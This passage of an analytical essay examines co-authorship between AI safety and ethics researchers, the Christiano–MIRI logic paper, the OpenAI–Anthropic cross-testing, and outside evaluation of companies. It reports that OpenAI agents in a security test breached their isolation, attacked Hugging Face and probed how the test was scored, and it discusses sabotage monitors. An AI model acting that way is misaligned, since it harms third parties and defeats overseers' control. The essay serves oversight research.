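The size of the mixed group is also uncertain, because the search terms match many irrelevant papers. The safety terms include "testing", "validation" and "explainability", and the ethics terms include "transparency" and "copyright". In a trial on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the search for safety terms wrongly accepted 41.3 percent of the papers it should have rejected, and the search for ethics terms wrongly accepted 56 percent. The language model removed many irrelevant papers afterwards, but the labels still depend on the terms. A researcher with ten safety papers counts as mixed if the word "transparency" causes just one of them to be labelled as ethics. The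 51 percent therefore doesn't show that half of these researchers do serious work in both fields.

The go-betweens are less special than they first appear. Roytburg and Miller looked at the shortest chains between safety and ethics authors and measured how many pass through the best-connected people:

| Share of safety–ethics chains | Real network | Labels shuffled | Partners changed |
|---|---|---|---|
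| Through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Through the top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Through the top 5%, after removing 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

About 58.0 percent of the co-authorship chains across the divide pass through the top 1 percent of researchers, about 46 people. If the labels were assigned at random, the figure would be 52.9 percent. Most of the concentration exists because a few people write many papers with many co-authors, as in other sciences, and the divide adds about five percentage points.

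Roytburg and Miller also call the connection between the fields extremely fragile, because removing top authors destroys it much faster than in the null models, but their figures don't support that comparison. After they removed 200 authors, the share of chains through the top 5 percent fell by 37 points in the real network, compared with 39 points in the null model with shuffled labels and 59 points in the one with changed partners.

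The study leaves out a good deal of AI safety research because it excludes preprints and journals, and many researchers outside universities don't publish at the conferences it covers. Its count of safety research also includes work on topics such as image classifiers that fail on unfamiliar pictures, although the people doing that work may never have thought about superintelligence.

### Papers that ignore the other field

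Two fields could have few authors in common and still read each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined the text of 3,555 papers, about half from each field. In the revised version of their study, a language model scored each paper on two scales. Engagement is how far a paper responds to the other field's positions, and integration is how far it brings the other field's concerns into its own work. The scales had no middle value, so the model couldn't hedge, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted scores below 3 as low. The two scores together put each paper into one of four groups:

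| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Low engagement | Disengagement: 3,373 papers | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 |
| High engagement | Radical confrontation: 32 | Critical bridging: 59 |

A coexisting paper lists the other field's concerns beside its own without discussing them. A confronting paper argues that the other field has framed the problem wrongly, for example that people who fear losing control of AI assume abilities that real systems often lack. A bridging paper might use a safety technique to study whose values a model should follow. Disengaged papers make up 95.4 percent of the total, which excludes 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.

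The scores are rather uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked all 172 papers that the model had first put in one of the three rare groups, and 100 of the disengaged ones. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. It was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where scores differed, they read the model's reasons and changed their own score if convinced. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but their scores were then no longer independent of the model's.

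A sample of 100 is also small for a group of more than 3,000. If one in a hundred of the papers the model classed as disengaged were actually engaged, about 34 engaged papers would be missing, a fifth of the number they found. They also left out "sociotechnical AI safety", work that brings social science into safety research, although they call it a natural candidate for bridging. Including it might have lowered the 95.4 percent figure.

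Most ethics and safety papers say little or nothing about the other field. About 75 percent of ethics papers and 60 percent of safety papers never mention it. Another 21 percent of ethics papers and 34 percent of safety papers mention it but still count as disengaged, usually because the mention is superficial.

Leaving out the other field shows a refusal to engage only if a paper had a reason to mention it, and many of these papers had none. For example, a proof about a fairness measure needn't discuss extinction. A proper test needs a baseline, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh didn't measure. One option is how often papers mention a neighbouring field when the two fields have no history of dispute.

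The results by topic give some indirect evidence that specialisation explains the lack of engagement between the two fields better than refusal does. Papers that engage with the other field cluster around the most contested subject, which is whose values AI should follow. If hostility caused most of the disengagement, engagement would be rarest on such divisive subjects. Methods for teaching an AI what people want appear in 25 percent of bridging papers and 38 percent of confronting ones, but in only 10 percent of disengaged papers. Work on making systems robust against errors and attacks, which is much less controversial, appears in 20 percent of disengaged papers and in none of the 91 that bridge or confront.

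Few papers are openly hostile to the other field. Only 32 reject its framing, 26 of them from ethics, and there are almost twice as many bridging papers. Some researchers may ignore a field because they think it isn't worth attacking, and their papers would look the same as those of someone who had never heard of it.

Researchers in the two fields also share some complaints, though they don't always notice. Among the 163 papers in the three rare groups, about three quarters from each side discuss how much evidence supports claims about safety, and researchers in both fields doubt that popular benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. A fairness researcher and a safety researcher could write a paper together about those benchmarks even if they disagree about extinction.

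### Two hundred AI safety papers

A map of AI safety alone looks much less divided. In 2026 social science doctoral students at Columbia University posted *What holds AI safety together?*, which covers 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. They chose the papers by hand, starting with well-known ones. They then followed forums and social media, searched for prominent researchers' other work and compared their selection with four reading lists.

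Chains of co-authors connect over 95 percent of the authors into a single group. This is compatible with strong homophily, since one paper by Cleo and Dan was enough to connect Ada, Ben, Cleo, Dan, Eva and Finn. The way the students collected papers also favours a connected network, because searching for a researcher's other papers adds papers that share an author with one already collected.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the three institutions that produced the most papers, but they ranked far below the elite universities on eigenvector centrality, which is higher for institutions that work with well-connected others. The students conclude that the companies are "surprisingly insular". That could be for reasons other than disagreement with universities about how to make AI safe. A company with hundreds of researchers can easily find co-authors among its own staff, and its lawyers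 may not want outsiders to see the model.

Other companies regularly write papers with academics. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of papers at leading AI conferences, found that Microsoft Research Asia and the Alibaba Group published the most papers with academic partners. Google and Meta also published many, but neither appears in the study's map of institutions that had written more than five papers together, so they seem to have spread their joint papers over many universities. Working for a company therefore doesn't rule out academic co-authors, though a joint paper on image recognition discloses less than one about the weaknesses of an unreleased model.

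The students found that people with several affiliations hold the AI safety network together. They make up less than 10 percent of authors but more than 60 percent of the most important go-betweens. Most changed sector in mid-career, not when they left graduate school for a first job. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a conference abstract from August 2026 that apparently belongs to the same project, says they "stitch together" the academic and commercial worlds.

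Part of this result follows from how go-betweens are defined. An author needs at least two papers in the collection to be a go-between, because everyone on a single paper is already connected through it. Authors with two or more papers are also the most likely to show two affiliations. A better comparison would be between authors who moved and authors with the same number of papers who stayed where they were.

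Readers on the forum mostly objected to the sample. One thought 200 papers was quite small and asked whether it included papers from fellowship programmes such as MATS, which has contributed to about 185. The reader suspected that such programmes might explain why universities look so central, because their mentors come from other institutions. Anna Thieser, one of the students, agreed that this was possible, since fellows might also list their graduate school as their affiliation.

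Another commenter, josh l, called the collection "a narrow base" that reflects what a few forums and teachers treat as the canon. He pointed out that about 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda, and suggested mapping citations as well. Thieser answered that every hand-picked sample reflects its compilers' opinions, and that a citation is harder to interpret than a joint paper because it may be approving or critical. She and her colleague had avoided choosing papers by keyword because they feared this would distort the results in such a scattered field. Roytburg and Miller's trouble with their search terms suggests that this fear was reasonable, but a canon leaves out obscure researchers, who are the most likely to have nobody to write with.

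Thieser and her colleague describe the field as a "trading zone", where universities, companies and non-profits exchange knowledge, money and computing power while staying independent. Their network fits this description. Institutions of the same type worked together only slightly more than chance would predict, with a score of 0.087 on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means they never work with other types. The data do not show whether the partners agreed about strategy, because the students collected no opinions.

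### Disagreement, training, venues and employers

Roytburg and Miller think the disputes about distraction and vagueness underlie the separation they measured, yet they conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. Their data can't show which kind of barrier matters more. Häggström (2026), in *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, argues that the apparent conflict comes mostly from misunderstandings, because people imagine that the fields compete for a fixed pool of attention and resources. He thinks the two fields should join forces against those who want to speed AI up. If he is right, many researchers avoid each other because of a disagreement they only believe they have, which publication data can't show either.

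Differences in training would produce much the same co-authorship pattern as disagreement would. Someone who teaches robots by trial and error and someone who interviews warehouse staff about surveillance have little to write together, even if they agree about every risk. Researchers also tend to meet their co-authors at conferences, and about a fifth of the papers Roytburg and Miller studied came from two conferences devoted mainly to ethics. The conference where they presented their results is meant to bring the fields together, but it also tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

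These causes are easy to confuse with disagreement because people who study the same things often think alike. The invented figures below describe 2,000 pairs of researchers. Pairs who study the same subject have a 5 percent chance of writing a paper together, and pairs who study different subjects have a 1 percent chance, whether or not they agree.

| | Pairs with the same subject | Pairs with different subjects | Joint papers | Share writing together |
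|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs who agree | 800 | 200 | 40 + 2 = 42 | 4.2% |
| 1,000 pairs who disagree | 200 | 800 | 10 + 8 = 18 | 1.8% |

Pairs who agree write together more than twice as often as pairs who don't, but agreement itself has no effect on co-authorship. Sulik and colleagues separated the effect of shared opinions from that of a shared research area among psychologists, but nobody has done this for AI safety.

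To separate the effect of disagreement on co-authorship from other causes, a study would need to ask researchers about the disputed questions every year and link their answers to their publications. Among pairs who share a subject, training, conferences and type of employer, it would compare those who agree with those who disagree. Following pairs over time would also help to identify why some stop writing together. Disagreement is the most likely cause if one of them has changed her mind but kept her job and subject, while the change of employer is the most likely cause if she has moved to a company and kept the same opinions.

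An experiment would give a clearer answer than co-authorship data. Researchers would receive real offers of a funded joint project, each with a brief description of the prospective partner's views on AI strategy. The organisers would randomly assign each researcher a partner who shared their approach or one who rejected it, and keep everything else the same. Any difference in acceptance rates would then be due to the disagreement. The experiment would also record refusals, whereas publication data include only finished projects.

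### Two fields and one organisation

Even a perfect measurement of the co-authorship gap between AI safety and AI ethics would be weak evidence about whether MIRI and its critics can cooperate. The two fields mostly study different problems, so many of their researchers have never had the chance to take part in a joint project. An organisation and its outside critics usually work on the same problem and often know each other.

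Roytburg and Miller's categories can't detect a dispute like MIRI's, because Yudkowsky, Christiano, Steinhardt and Amodei would probably all count as safety researchers. If Yudkowsky and Steinhardt had written a paper together after their argument in 2013, it would have raised homophily by linking two members of the same field.

Joint papers do not show that their authors agree about strategy either. Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Olah all helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. They also advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI's research that year, and their opinions of it differed. To write the paper, they had to agree on a list of practical problems, but not on the merits of MIRI's work.

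Much cooperation never produces a joint paper. A co-authorship network wouldn't show Wei Dai's visits to MIRI's workshops or Open Philanthropy's grants to the institute, so Dai and Open Philanthropy would look as distant from MIRI as people who had refused to cooperate with it.

A researcher could apply the method to MIRI by listing everyone who had published on its topics and checking whether its public critics wrote with its staff less often than others did. The numbers would be tiny. Suppose three of five critics had written with MIRI staff, and four of six others had. The critics' rate would be lower, at 60 percent against 67, but a joint paper by a fourth critic would raise it to 80 percent and reverse the result. With so few people, asking each of them why they had or hadn't worked with MIRI would be more informative.

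## Joint work on limited tasks without agreement on strategy

In November 2012 Paul Christiano took an idea about mathematical logic to a week-long workshop at MIRI (then called SIAI). By March 2013 he had a draft paper, with Eliezer Yudkowsky among his co-authors. The two disagreed about how to make AI safe, both then and for years afterwards. They could work together because each could check and use the result, whoever was right about strategy. AI companies, their rivals and outside testers have since found similar tasks to work on together, although one side usually owns the evidence.

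### Christiano's dispute with MIRI

Christiano and MIRI disagreed about whether anyone can align "messy" AI, which developers build by searching for whatever works. The main search method today is gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers in a neural network step by step to reduce its errors. MIRI's leading researchers preferred "principled" AI, designed from theories similar to Bayesian probability so that its makers can explain why it acts as it does.

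Both sides agreed that a very intelligent machine could have a silly goal, that most advanced AIs would by default try to gain resources and deceive their operators, and that patching one dangerous behaviour would usually leave its cause in place.

MIRI's researchers believed that people can often clear up a confusion by working out which algorithm would produce it. They wanted to do this for intelligence and arrive at something like minimax, the rule a chess program uses to choose the move that leaves its opponent's best reply as weak as possible. A person can follow every step of minimax. A neural network trained to guess which mathematical statements are true might guess well, but its makers would still not know how to reason about such statements, so they would have no good explanation of why a more powerful version should be safe.

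Christiano thought safety researchers were unlikely to invent a better kind of AI than everyone else, because they are a small minority of AI researchers. He worried that if the safe kind was much weaker, people would use the unsafe kind. He wanted to take whatever technique worked best, such as deep learning, and find a general way to make it serve human values without making it weaker. He expected that either this was possible or someone could clearly explain why it wasn't. Even a clear explanation of failure would help, because it would show developers that they had to coordinate.

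Wei Dai thought both sides were too optimistic. He expected an AI that serves complex human values to cost more to design, maintain and secure than one with a simple goal.

Christiano worked out much of this position after 2012, but the two sides already held very different views while finishing the paper. In the October 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could turn a powerful system "built of arbitrary stuff" into a Friendly AI. When Karnofsky asked what Christiano was doing, Muehlhauser said Christiano was writing a journal version of the result from the November workshop.

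### A theory that describes its own probabilities

The paper is about a limit that the logician Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s. In a formal language rich enough for arithmetic, we can number the sentences and use those numbers to write sentences about other sentences, or about themselves. If the language could also define "true", so that calling a sentence true always amounted to asserting it, someone could write a sentence G that means "G is not true". G would then be true exactly when it was not true, which is a contradiction, so a consistent theory can't define truth for its own language.

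Logicians usually avoid the problem by defining truth in a second, stronger language, which can't define its own truth either. They can also allow some sentences to be neither true nor false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) quotes the objection that the language then has no way to test whether a sentence is undefined. MIRI hoped that a way round Tarski's limit would also help with the Löbian obstacle to an AI approving its successors.

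Christiano proposed using probability in place of truth. Let P(φ) be the probability that a system gives to the sentence φ. The probabilities have to be coherent, so that, for example, P(φ) equals P(φ and ψ) plus P(φ and not ψ). The system's language also contains a symbol for P, which lets it make statements about its own probabilities. The paper asks for those statements to be right in the following sense, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

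if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1

In other words, if the probability of φ really lies between a and b, the system is certain that it does.

The probabilistic version of Tarski's sentence shows why this works. Let G mean "the system gives G a probability below 0.3". There are three cases:

- Suppose P(G) is 0.2. The system is then certain that P(G) lies between 0.1 and 0.3, which makes it certain of G. P(G) would have to be 1, so 0.2 is impossible.
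- Suppose P(G) is 0.5. The system is then certain that P(G) lies between 0.3 and 0.7, which makes it certain that G is false. P(G) would have to be 0, so 0.5 is impossible.
- Suppose P(G) is exactly 0.3. The system is certain that P(G) lies between 0.299 and 0.301, and within any narrower range around 0.3, but it needn't be certain on which side of 0.3 it falls. It can give a 30 percent chance to "just below" and 70 percent to "0.3 or just above". Since "just below" is what G asserts, P(G) is 0.3, and there is no contradiction.

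The system can therefore determine its own probabilities to any number of decimal places, but not exactly. Christiano considered this a modest limitation and said he never relied on exact comparisons of decimal numbers when writing code.

The proof that such a P exists for every sentence at once starts from the collection of all coherent assignments of probabilities. Each assignment has a set of partners, which are the assignments that give probability 1 to all the true statements of this kind about it. The required P is an assignment that is its own partner. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists if every set of partners is non-empty, contains all mixtures of its members, and changes without sudden breaks from one assignment to the next. The theorem doesn't show how to compute it.

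### Why the proof didn't depend on strategy

The four authors were Christiano, then at Berkeley, Yudkowsky at MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász at Google. They spent most of the workshop proving that successive versions of Christiano's idea could not work. A day after the workshop was due to end, they had a version that looked as if it might work.

Strangers could check the proof without having an opinion on whether MIRI or Christiano had the better plan, because no step of it assumes anything about how people will build AI. One reader of the draft pointed out that the main theorem, as printed, was trivial because it covered only sentences that don't mention P, and a system can satisfy that condition by giving each of them a probability of 0 or 1. Christiano agreed and explained that a single prime mark was missing and that the proof covered the harder case. He also adopted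 another reader's suggestion for a cleaner way to write one step. In the comments on *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth*, two readers worked out a replacement for one of the axioms, and another noticed that the explanation had the liar sentence the wrong way round.

Strategy did influence the choice of problem. Yudkowsky said the group kept going past the failed versions because it hoped to find something a self-modifying AI could use. He thought that without that hope, the week would have produced only more impossibility results.

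Strategy also affected how much each side valued the result. For MIRI it was an unfinished step, because nobody had shown that it removed the Löbian obstacle. Gary Drescher described an agent that satisfied the paper's conditions and could still take a sure payoff of 5 over a gamble worth 9 on average. But someone who expected theories of ideal agents to be useless for AI could still value the theorem as mathematics. According to MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013), Christiano presented the approach at a Harvard logic seminar that October, after several more MIRI workshops had developed it.

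Cooperation is unusually easy in mathematics, because anyone with the training can check a proof without being granted access. Christiano and MIRI were also on good terms. Cooperation is harder when a company holds the models and records that an outsider needs.

### Two companies test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. The companies compete for customers and staff, and they quarrelled over commercial terms while preparing the results. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models on 1 August because OpenAI's engineers had used Anthropic's coding tool before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI described its use as ordinary benchmarking and safety work. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reported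 that Anthropic still said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The two companies published their results on 27 August.

Anthropic and OpenAI both used the interfaces that ordinary developers use, and each switched off some safety filters that would have interfered with the tests. Their access wasn't equal, since Anthropic could not run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, whereas OpenAI quoted passages of Claude's reasoning. Each company published its own findings, after exchanging results with the other to avoid serious misunderstandings (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*).

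| Tester | What it tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping a simulated user do harm | OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more than Claude Opus 4 did; OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were cautious |
| Anthropic | Flattering users or agreeing too readily | A problem to some degree in every model except o3 |
| Anthropic | Refusing harmless requests in extreme scenarios | About 4% of cases for o3, under 1% for Claude Sonnet 4 |
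| OpenAI | Keeping to the operator's instructions when a user contradicts them | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| OpenAI | Resisting tricks meant to defeat safety training | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| OpenAI | Answering factual questions without browsing | The Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini refused less and made up more |

Both companies reported results that favoured their rival, which makes the exchange more credible than marketing. Anthropic judged that, overall, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were as well aligned as its own models or better, although its detailed findings put o4-mini among the weaker models on misuse.

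Neither company claimed to have made a precise comparison, and both had reasons not to. For one of its tests, OpenAI reused conversations in which people had found weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, so the test may have missed other weaknesses in Claude. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4 to score the conversations in its own tests, although it rarely had information about which model it was judging. In an adversarial collaboration, the two sides would have agreed beforehand on the tests and how to interpret the results.

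The exchange had modest effects, and neither company announced a change of strategy. OpenAI (2025) said that Anthropic's tests supported its own finding that reasoning models tend to be safer, and that the weaknesses Anthropic found broadly matched problems OpenAI was already working on. It also valued Anthropic's less conventional test scenarios. Bowman and colleagues wrote that they had learned about limitations in Anthropic's models from OpenAI's results, and that testing OpenAI's models had helped them improve their tools.

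This exchange is limited evidence about disagreement over approach, because both companies train frontier models and try to make them safe through further training and testing. A company would disagree more with a critic who thinks it should stop training such models. But the exchange shows that a narrow agreement can outlast a quarrel about something else if the parties keep the two matters separate.

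### An outside report on OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a computer-security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that METR and Redwood Research were helping it with an outside assessment of how the models had behaved. METR had done similar work before. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Holden Karnofsky helped write, assessed the risk from Anthropic's own models, and Anthropic released an independent review by METR alongside it.

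Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe their terms in unusual detail:

- They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and took no payment from the company.
- They answered seven specific questions, mostly about 7 to 13 July. Earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were outside their scope.
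- OpenAI gave them more than a thousand complete transcripts and enough computing access to analyse them quickly.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they could describe the scope and terms of the work.
- They could also tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description of what it was. They stated that it had not.

OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it was published.

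The two sides differed over how much an outsider should investigate. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to determine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower study can give the public basic facts sooner. The investigators could therefore do a small part of what METR wanted without first resolving the disagreement over the rest.

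Both reports appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's was 37 pages long and the outside one 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored, and were less interested in stealing its answers. A critic pointed out in *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* that OpenAI's report contained essentially none of the models' own reasoning. The outside report quoted that reasoning, so readers learned something from it that they would not have learned from the company.

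It is harder to tell which of OpenAI's actions resulted from the outside work. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the assessment had informed its own analysis. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI also announced changes including tighter limits on network access during tests, alerts to staff within 30 minutes and an automatic pause if nobody resolves a problem. OpenAI may have planned all of these before the outsiders arrived.

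### The evaluator pledges and "Pacing the Frontier"

A company that invites investigators after an incident chooses when they come. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators. He also called for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress and for governments to cooperate globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

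The pledges require less agreement than the rest of Amodei's plan. Companies can accept evaluators while disagreeing about whether, or how much, the industry should slow down. Someone who wants a halt can also support the evaluators, hoping the findings will strengthen the case for one.

By early October the pledges were less than four weeks old and had little track record. Their value will depend on what the evaluators can see and whether they can publish it without the company's consent. An embedded evaluator can notice problems before an incident, but after months inside a company may also come to depend on its goodwill.

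Signing a public letter, such as "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, is a much more limited form of cooperation than a test, because it gives nobody access to a model and produces no new evidence. At most, a letter makes later commitments easier by showing how many others would support them. It is hard to tell whether "Pacing the Frontier" had that effect, because the Hugging Face attack happened the same month and gave companies a separate reason to act.

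In *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears*, Mitchell (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce shared safety thresholds. Someone would have to measure whether a model had crossed a threshold, and outside evaluators could do that even if they thought the threshold was in the wrong place.

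### Terms an outsider should seek

Suppose a researcher who thinks a company should stop building advanced AI agrees to test the company's monitoring system, which is meant to catch models that sabotage their tasks. The cases above suggest that she should ask for five terms before she starts.

An outside researcher testing a company's monitor needs a written question, such as "In what share of sabotage attempts does the monitor raise an alarm?" If the monitor catches 900 of 1,000 attempts, both sides can accept that its success rate on such attempts is probably between 88 and 92 percent. The company may consider this good enough to continue and the researcher may consider it a reason to stop, but they can run the test without settling that. A written question also helps readers see what the test left out. Wijk and colleagues listed their seven questions and the subjects outside their scope,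 which let other people object to the gaps. The researcher should also be free to publish any question that the company refused to let her ask.

The outside researcher also needs access to the data and should choose the sample herself. If she picks 1,000 transcripts at random and finds no sabotage, she can be about 95 percent confident that it occurs in fewer than 0.3 percent of all transcripts (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In a collection of 20,000, that could still mean almost 60 cases. If the company picks the transcripts, she can't draw this conclusion, because it may have left the bad ones out.

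Access for outside researchers includes the tools they use for analysis. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the copy of the outside report on Less Wrong, noted that the investigators could not question the main model involved. The investigators had so little time that they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to read transcripts, although one of those models had played a minor part in the incident. In one case, the model doing the analysis failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigators had no evidence that this was deliberate, but an outsider would do better to use at least one tool from another developer.

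Freedom to publish matters most when the results are bad. Suppose ten companies commission reviews and four of the reviews find serious faults. If each company can suppress its own review, readers may see only the six reassuring ones and conclude that nothing is wrong anywhere, even though every reviewer was honest. A company has good reasons to remove passwords, personal data or details that would help an attacker. The researcher could give the company two weeks to ask for such cuts, and keep the right to say if the company had removed something important. Wijk and colleagues had that right, although OpenAI had the final say on what non-public information they could publish.

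The agreement should name a person at the company who must reply to the findings in writing by a set date. Muehlhauser had a point when he told Dai that answering critics takes a lot of time, but answering one set of findings is a far smaller burden. A written reply would also show which changes the company made because of the findings, something readers cannot easily work out from OpenAI's list of reforms.

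Finally, the work needs an agreed end. Christiano's workshop lasted about a week, and the two companies released their test results on the same day. The outside investigators at OpenAI had planned to spend two days there, but the company invited them back twice because the first data were inadequate. This improved the report, but it meant they needed OpenAI's permission to finish properly. The researcher could fix a publication date and agree in advance how much extra time she gets if the data arrive late or incomplete. Once she has published, she can leave without explaining why she won't help with something else.

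Few outsiders can get all five terms. A well-known testing organisation can refuse a bad offer more easily than a doctoral student, and a company under public pressure has more reason to agree to them. Common rules would help because outsiders would not have to bargain separately each time. OpenAI thought further standardisation would make tests between companies easier to run, and that government institutes and similar independent evaluators could be particularly useful here.

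### Whether joint work mainly helps the organisation's reputation

Some critics think that even a well-designed joint project benefits the organisation too much. One commenter on the Less Wrong copy of the outside report argued against calling it independent, since OpenAI could remove material and decide whether to invite the same people again. In the commenter's view, OpenAI got the good publicity of an outside investigation without the scrutiny. The commenter praised the investigators' work, blamed OpenAI for the terms, and wanted a neutral body with the powers of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes. The commenter also suggested that the law should require companies to cooperate if they wouldn't do so voluntarily.

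A site editor who featured the report accepted that it was limited but thought it much better than having only the company's account. The report's contents support this view. They include an attack by hundreds of the company's agents on another company, which is poor publicity, and the investigators disclosed enough about their terms for readers to allow for them when reading the findings. But this justifies the report only as a first step, and a company could keep offering the same narrow terms after every incident for as long as people accepted them.

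Joint work lent credibility to MIRI too. One reader of the 2013 logic paper wrote that it had made him much more confident that MIRI would succeed in its mission, though his confidence was still low. The theorem was good evidence that MIRI could attract capable mathematicians and help them produce original work, but much weaker evidence that such work would make AI safe, which was the point in dispute. An outsider can make readers less likely to confuse the two by stating the disagreement publicly, as Christiano did that July in the comments on Dai's post. His later research followed his own approach, so writing the paper hadn't committed him to MIRI's.

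The critics are right that these projects did not change strategy. MIRI did not adopt Christiano's plan after the workshop, and OpenAI and Anthropic went on building more powerful models after testing each other's. But the opponents were able to work together because they avoided strategy, and refusing to cooperate would usually have left it unchanged too. The findings can still matter to the strategic debate. For example, evidence from METR could change the views of the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, but METR can gather it only if companies let it test their models.

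The objection is strongest when an organisation wants the outsider's name more than the findings. A company facing a new law might invite a famous critic to spend a day looking at a few documents, then cite the visit as proof of openness. In deciding whether to help, the critic should count the boost to the company's reputation as a harm, and the visit would do little good for others to offset it. Whether the company lets the critic publish is a good test of what it wants. If it refuses, the critic should usually decline, because the company could advertise the visit while nobody outside learned what the critic had found.
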